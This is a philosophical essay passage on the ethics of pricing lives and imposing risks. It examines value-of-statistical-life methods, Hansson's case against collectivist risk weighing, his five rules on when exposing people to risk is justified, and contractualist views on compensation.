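Aldred accepts that anyone can work out the value of a life implied by a past decision, but denies that this value should bind the next decision. The officials may have had other reasons for their decision, or the public may have opposed it. This weakens the claim that governments already put a price on lives, but does not refute Sunstein's argument for openness.

### Surveys and the influence of income

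Analysts who don't want to rely on wages can use contingent valuation to price safety too. But people tend to offer about the same amount for a small reduction in risk as for a much larger one. They may be naming an amount they could comfortably give to a good cause.

When people offer the same amount to avoid risks of different sizes, the implied value of a life depends on the risk used in the question. Someone who offers £100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death implies a value of £10 million. If the same person also offers £100 to avoid a risk three times as large, the value falls to £3.3 million. An analyst could get almost any figure by choosing the size of the risk. Better surveys may reduce the problem, but averaging more answers of this kind won't.

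Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. In *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making*, Nyborg explains why adding up people's willingness to pay favours the rich. A person's gain in well-being from a project equals the difference between what she would pay for it and what she does pay, multiplied by how much an extra dollar matters to her. Standard analysis leaves out the multiplication, which is harmless only if an extra dollar matters equally to everyone. Nyborg cites a study of happiness surveys from 50 countries in which a 1 per cent rise in household income reduced the importance of extra money by 1.26 per cent.

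Suppose a rich man would pay $300 to have a flight path moved from over his house to over a poor woman's, and she would pay $100 to prevent it. Without adjusting for income, moving it has a net benefit of $200. If his income is four times hers, the survey result implies that a dollar matters only about 17 per cent as much to him as to her. His $300 then counts as about $52 against her $100, so the flight path should stay where it is.

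Hansson suggests an adjustment of this kind. But Nyborg notes that economists have no generally accepted way to measure how much money matters to different people, so the weights will be controversial. A single national value of life, such as DOT's, avoids the worst result, in which a death in a rich district would count for more than one in a poor district. It doesn't correct the prices used for quieter streets, shorter journeys or better views in the same analysis.

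### From dangerous jobs to drinking water

Using one value of life everywhere assumes transferability across contexts, meaning that a value from one setting holds in another. Hansson gives the example of the EPA, which analyzed a new limit on arsenic in drinking water using values of life derived from the extra pay of men in dangerous jobs.

Those men differed from the people whom the limit would protect. They faced accidents, which often kill at once, while the water drinkers faced cancer, which many people dread more. The men were also paid for their risk, while households receive nothing for drinking water that contains arsenic. Even among workers, the pay for risk varies for reasons that have little to do with danger. Sunstein reports that Ackerman and Heinzerling point out that in some studies the value for union members is more than double that for other workers, and that white workers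 receive far more for taking risks than African American workers do.

One defence of transferring values is that it costs less than deriving new ones for every analysis. That is a good reason when the stakes are small or no better evidence exists. For arsenic, Hansson follows Heinzerling in pointing out that analysts could have studied what people pay for bottled water, or asked them what they would pay for less arsenic in their tap water. Neither source is ideal, since people also buy bottled water for its taste and surveys have the faults just described, but both at least concern drinking water.

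The other defence is consistency. If every analysis used its own value of life, nobody could compare the results. Hansson agrees that the method needs transferable values for this reason. But consistency only requires treating similar cases alike, so a defender has to show that a death from arsenic and a death in a factory are similar in every way that matters. This defence depends on the sameness thesis, the claim that a consequence has the same value in every context.

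Hansson gives several reasons to doubt that preventing a death should be assigned the same monetary value in every context. It may be right to spend more on protecting people from risks they can't avoid than from risks they could easily avoid and, for similar reasons, to spend more on protecting children. A society may also reasonably pay more to prevent a killing than to prevent most other deaths, because it regards killing as especially pernicious.

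The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. Its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) mentions both ethical and economic grounds for a separate value. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing Viscusi's comment that it had "no sound rationale" (CPSC 2026). It also objected that the method was inconsistent with other agencies' practice and lacked empirical support.

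The evidence for exactly double was thin, as even a researcher whose work the commission had used told it, but that doesn't support a ratio of one. The commission's return to equal values rests on the sameness thesis or on convenience. Public opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Banzhaf recalls that when the EPA set a lower value for elderly people in 2003, the outcry forced it to retreat. Many people who would favour children over adults may therefore still refuse to value the elderly less.

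### Should every agency pay the same?

Viscusi offers the strongest argument for a uniform value. He proposes that governments equalize what they spend per life saved across all their programmes. Suppose one agency spends $10 million for each life it saves and another spends $1 million. Moving $10 million from the first agency to the second would lose one life and save ten, at no extra cost. Further transfers would keep producing a net gain in lives until both agencies spend the same amount on the last life they save.

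Real differences can be much larger. Aldred quotes an estimate that British decisions implied a value of under £1,000 per life when the government declined to require child-proof medicine containers, and over £20 million per life in safety standards for high-rise flats. He warns that such figures may mislead, because officials may also have considered the difficulty disabled people have opening the containers. Part of the apparent waste may therefore reflect this difficulty, which the estimate left out.

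Hansson's first answer to Viscusi is that governments can't separate spending on safety from other spending. A single price for safety would require the kind of synopticism he criticizes. This is a serious objection if the $10 million is what a regulation makes factories spend. If the regulation were repealed, the factories' owners would keep the money, one more worker would die, and the other agency would have no extra money to save ten people. But the objection doesn't apply when one road authority can spend the same $10 million at either of two junctions.

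He also answers that context can matter morally. Suppose the expensive programme protects a child from polluted tap water, and the cheap one protects ten adults from accidents in a sport they could easily give up. Hansson's reasons would favour the child, but they would have to be strong enough to outweigh ten lives. The CPSC's withdrawn guidance would have counted the child as two adults, so the transfer would still save ten lives and lose the equivalent of two. If all eleven people are drivers at similar junctions, context gives no reason to refuse the transfer.

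## Whether benefits to some can outweigh risks to others

When a road authority moves $10 million from one junction to another, it makes some drivers safer and others less safe. The calculation that favours the move adds up lives saved and lost, regardless of whose they are. It relies on interpersonal compensability, the assumption that a larger gain to one person cancels a loss to another. Interpersonal comparability is the weaker assumption that someone can tell whether the gain or the loss is larger. A thief may get more pleasure from a bicycle than its owner did, but one can accept this comparison without thinking that the thief's pleasure makes up for the owner's loss.

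Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* contrasts two ways of weighing. Write bᵢ for person i's benefits from an option and rᵢ for that person's costs and risks, all in the same unit. Collectivist weighing accepts the option if

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

Under individualist weighing, an option is acceptable only if the benefit bᵢ exceeds the risk rᵢ for every person who bears any cost or risk. An option that passes this test also passes the collectivist one, because individual surpluses add up to a total surplus, but an option can pass the collectivist test and still fail the individualist one.

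Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinical trial would leave each of 200 patients worse off by 5 units and give 100,000 future patients a benefit of 1 unit each. A conventional risk analyst would accept the trial because the total benefit exceeds the total harm by 99,000 units. An ethics committee would reject it because such committees normally weigh risks and benefits for each person separately, and every participant would be worse off.

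People may use both methods for the same lake. A doctor advising a woman who eats fish from the lake weighs the harm from contaminants against the nutritional value of the fish. Both concern her own health, and the doctor doesn't consider the income of local fishermen. But an agency deciding how much a factory may discharge into the lake weighs the factory's profits against the woman's risk.

Hansson sees no obvious way to derive this difference from consistent principles of preventive health or social priorities. A doctor's special duty to a patient could explain why medicine is strict, but not why governments are lenient. If anything, one would expect stricter protection for someone living beside a factory, who usually can't refuse its smoke, than for a patient, who can refuse to join a trial.

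### A factory and its neighbours

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) describes a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic advantages to the country outweigh its health risks. The whole risk falls on the people who live nearby, who receive a much smaller share of the advantages.

Suppose that 1,000 neighbours each gain 20 from a factory but bear a risk with a cost of 100, while a million other people gain 1 each. The benefits total 1,020,000 and the risks 100,000, leaving a surplus of 920,000, yet every neighbour loses 80. If the million others paid each neighbour 80, at a cost of 0.08 per person, the neighbours would break even.

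| | Each neighbour | Each other person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | −80 | +1 | +920,000 |
| Payment of 80 per neighbour | 0 | +0.92 | +920,000 |

The payment makes the factory a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. A payment of 81 would also satisfy individualist weighing. But the total is the same in both rows, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone paid the neighbours.

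Even without the payment, the factory passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers and still gain. Zerbe and Scott explain in *(Almost) Everybody Wins* that economists developed this test in the 1930s because nearly every policy has losers and would therefore fail a strict Pareto test. The economist Nicholas Kaldor thought that whether the winners should actually pay was a political question. The test's supporters also hoped to avoid comparing different people's well-being, but they treated a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which is itself such a comparison.

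Zerbe and Scott defend cost-benefit analysis but reject this justification for it. Winners almost never compensate losers, and the expense of finding the losers, measuring their losses and paying them often exceeds a project's net gain. In the factory example, administrative costs above 920 per neighbour would use up the entire surplus.

In his 2000 talk, Hansson finds it strange that risk analysis coexists with mainstream welfare economics. Economists who rely on the Pareto criterion don't let one person's advantage outweigh another's disadvantage, but risk analysts routinely do. The Pareto criterion rules out giving rich people's money to a poor woman who lives near a factory if they object, while risk analysis lets the same rich people expose her to pollution if they benefit enough. Since many economists accept the Kaldor-Hicks test, the conflict is partly within economics. But the test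 resolves the conflict by giving up the protection for individuals that made the Pareto criterion attractive.

If the winners do pay, they still have to decide whether to compensate people for the risk or for the illness itself. Suppose each of the 1,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an illness that costs 100,000. The winners could give every neighbour 80 in advance, or put the 80,000 into a fund for anyone who falls ill. On average one neighbour will fall ill, although if the risks are independent there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody will. If the winners pay in advance, a neighbour who falls ill will have received only 80.

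Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers this callous. He writes within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if principles nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Some contractualists judge a person's complaint before anyone knows who will suffer, and discount it by the probability of harm. Endörfer argues that they can justify paying people for the risk but not for the injury. He prefers to judge complaints from the position of the person the activity will foreseeably injure.

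A fund has limits too, especially if the illness is fatal. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* considers harms that people can repair but not compensate, and argues that it is wrong to risk more of this harm than anyone could realistically repair.

### The gas leak

Hansson illustrates the point about fairness with a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one available person can repair it. If the manager sends him in, he has a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. The manager can instead release the gas outdoors, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 probability of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a manager who minimizes expected deaths would send the repairman in. Hansson thinks that a rational manager may refuse, because sending the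 repairman in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

A common defence of expected values is that they reliably predict actual outcomes over large numbers. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. Hansson grants that sending the repairman in is likewise a fairly safe way to minimize actual deaths. Refusing to send him will almost certainly lead to more deaths, so if refusing is reasonable, the reason must be how the risk is distributed.

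The case doesn't show that releasing the gas is right, since about ten people would probably die. Individualist weighing doesn't recommend it either, because the neighbours would bear a risk for the repairman's benefit, just as he would bear one for theirs. It also matters whether he volunteers or the manager orders him in, which Hansson doesn't specify.

His later version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is easier to accept. The choice there is between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing a hundred people to a 0.01 probability each. Sparing the one person adds only 0.1 expected deaths, compared with 9.1 in the gas leak. Zemeska (2025) gives contractualists a reason to treat such cases differently even when the expected losses are equal. Only actual people can have the kind of reasons that contractualism requires, so the claims of definite individuals take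 priority. This could justify sparing the one person when the expected deaths are close, but it is a much weaker reason for accepting about nine more expected deaths.

### Hansson's five rules

Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed by others to risks of harm, for instance to their health or property. A prima facie right holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. An absolute right would be unworkable because almost everything people do slightly increases someone else's risk.

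The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a tradition in which stealing a penny violates a person's rights has no principled basis for holding that only risks above a certain probability do so. If imposing a risk required the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident of a town could veto every car in it.

Hansson therefore asks when other reasons override the right, a question he calls the exemption problem. He works towards an answer through five rules, revising each of the first four because of a counterexample.

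1. Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless a greater benefit outweighs it. The benefit can go to anyone, so this rule allows the factory to leave each neighbour 80 worse off.
2. The greater benefit must go to the person who bears the risk. This protects the neighbours but forbids car traffic, since a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from the driving of most of the strangers who endanger her.
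3. Alternatively, the person may share the same risk with others in a system whose benefits to her outweigh it. Drivers may now endanger one another, because each gains from being allowed to drive. But suppose a woman lives near a factory whose product she never uses, and buys another product from a distant factory. A neighbour of the distant factory uses only the first product. Each bears a small risk for the other's benefit, and both may come out ahead, but the rule forbids the exchange because the risks differ.
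4. The risk must be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. This allows the exchange between the two neighbours. It also allows a society in which one class does the dangerous work and lives only marginally better than it would outside society, while another class enjoys safety and most of the benefits.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that each person who bears risks receives a fair share of its advantages.

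The last rule requires a defender of the factory to give a reason for exposing a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms Smith. In ordinary risk analysis, the defender only has to show that society should accept the risk. Hansson adds that a good enough reason overrides her right not to be exposed but does not cancel it, so those who expose her may still owe her something, such as advance warning or help if she falls ill.

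### People who gain nothing from the risk

Hansson grants that strictly requiring each person's risks to be outweighed by benefits to that same person would stop all car traffic and probably make society impossible. His later rules avoid this by letting people exchange risks, but some people have little to gain from the exchange. Endörfer gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. In this example, ten million people live under flight paths but cannot benefit from air travel. Each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will be injured.

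To permit the flights, Hansson would have to show that Jeb gains enough from other risky activities, such as the driving of ambulances and fire engines. A full answer would cover every risk and benefit to Jeb and to everyone else. This calculation would be far larger than a cost-benefit analysis of air travel, and it resembles the synopticism that Hansson criticizes. He could reply that his rule is a standard for public debate, which people can apply by looking for groups that plainly lose. This would identify the factory's neighbours as such a group but leave closer cases unsettled.

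*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two other ways to save such a right. One treats a risk as a violation only above some threshold, and the other permits infringements but always requires compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the right seems doomed unless someone can show which threshold matters morally. Hansson's exchange of risks is a third approach, so this conclusion doesn't directly refute it. But without a threshold, his system of exchange has to cover even the most trivial risks.

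### Whether losers win in the end

Defenders of collectivist weighing can reply that people who lose from one project will gain from others. Zerbe and Scott tested this idea in a computer simulation. Each run had between 1 and 100 projects whose benefits exceeded their costs. The program divided each project's benefits equally among a randomly selected 1 to 100 per cent of the population. It charged the costs to everyone according to their income group's share of US income tax.

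After about 20 projects, roughly 90 per cent of people had gained overall. More projects didn't raise this figure, because the top tenth of taxpayers paid about 70 per cent of the costs. When everyone paid the same amount, the share who gained approached 100 per cent. Even when mistaken forecasts gave each project a 40 per cent chance of costing more than it was worth, an average of 78 per cent of people gained.

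The result depends on benefits being spread by chance. In another version, people who benefited from one project were more likely to benefit from the next. When each win raised a person's weight in the next draw by less than 10 per cent, 91 per cent of the runs left at least 90 per cent of people better off. With larger advantages, the results varied so much that Zerbe and Scott no longer assume that nearly everyone gains.

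The costs in the simulation are taxes, so it leaves out losses like those of the factory's neighbours. Zerbe and Scott acknowledge that it can't properly represent projects with large non-monetary costs. If a country of 1,001 towns with 1,000 people each builds one such factory in every town, each person loses 80 from the local factory and gains 1,000 from the others, for a net gain of 920. If one town gets all 1,001 factories, each of its residents loses 80,080 and everyone else gains 1,001. The total surplus is the same either way. If companies build where land is cheapest, or where poor residents would pay least to keep them out, the factories are likely to end up close together.

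If the gains do spread widely, the argument supports Hansson more than it refutes him, because such a system works to nearly everyone's advantage. Zerbe and Scott also suggest that officials could review earlier projects and direct later benefits to the people who lost, which would bring their approach closer to his demand for equity. However, neither widespread gains nor later projects can help a neighbour killed by the first factory.

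### Risks that medicine allows

Hansson's contrast with medicine may be overstated. Phase 1 studies, the earliest tests of a new treatment in people, frequently offer participants little or no prospect of benefit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research*. Some give healthy volunteers a single dose to see whether they can tolerate it. Even trials that may help their patients often include blood draws or biopsies done only for research. These procedures carry what ethicists call net risks, which are risks not outweighed by benefits to the participant. A committee that counted only benefits to the participant would have to forbid them all, but research codes also allow committees to count benefits to society.

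The contrast holds better for ordinary treatment and for trials that compare two treatments. Many ethicists accept such a trial only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better, so that nobody has to accept care that the profession considers inferior. Phase 1 studies protect volunteers mainly through consent and limits on risk. A healthy volunteer can refuse, while the factory's neighbours can avoid the risk only by moving away. But regulators couldn't simply require the consent of all 1,000 neighbours, because any one of them could then block the factory, and Hansson wants to avoid such a veto.

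### What counts as equitable

Hansson calls his fifth rule preliminary and says it needs further specification. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an equitable system may have to remove or offset social inequalities caused by disease and disability. Most disputes would remain even then. Suppose one system of workplace safety gives office workers a net benefit of 100 each and miners 40, while another gives office workers 60 and miners 50. Both groups gain from either system. If the groups are the same size, the first system has the larger total, but the miners, who are worse off than the office workers under both systems, do better under the second.

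The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed in much this way about what people would choose if they didn't know their future place in society. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest expected value. Hansson uses such disagreements to argue against theories that base morality on a hypothetical agreement. His own word "equitable" is open to the same disagreement, since Rawls and Harsanyi could both accept the fifth rule and still choose different systems.

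Contractualists can make the idea more definite, because they compare individual complaints without adding them up. They wouldn't kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, since no single person's discomfort is as bad as his death. Of the two safety systems, the first leaves each miner 10 worse off than the second would, while the second leaves each office worker 40 worse off than the first would. A contractualist who considered only the size of each person's loss would choose the first system, even though it is more unequal.

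With risks, contractualists must also decide whether to discount a complaint by its probability. Discounting makes the complaint of someone under a flight path tiny, so the planes may fly. Without discounting, that person's possible loss of an arm outweighs any passenger's loss from not flying, so the planes must stay on the ground. Endörfer favours not discounting but argues that compensation makes this approach less restrictive than its critics suppose. On his view, the factory might be allowed to operate if the million people who benefit from it compensated any neighbour who fell ill. At 100,000 for the one expected case, this would cost each of them 0.10 out of a gain of 1.
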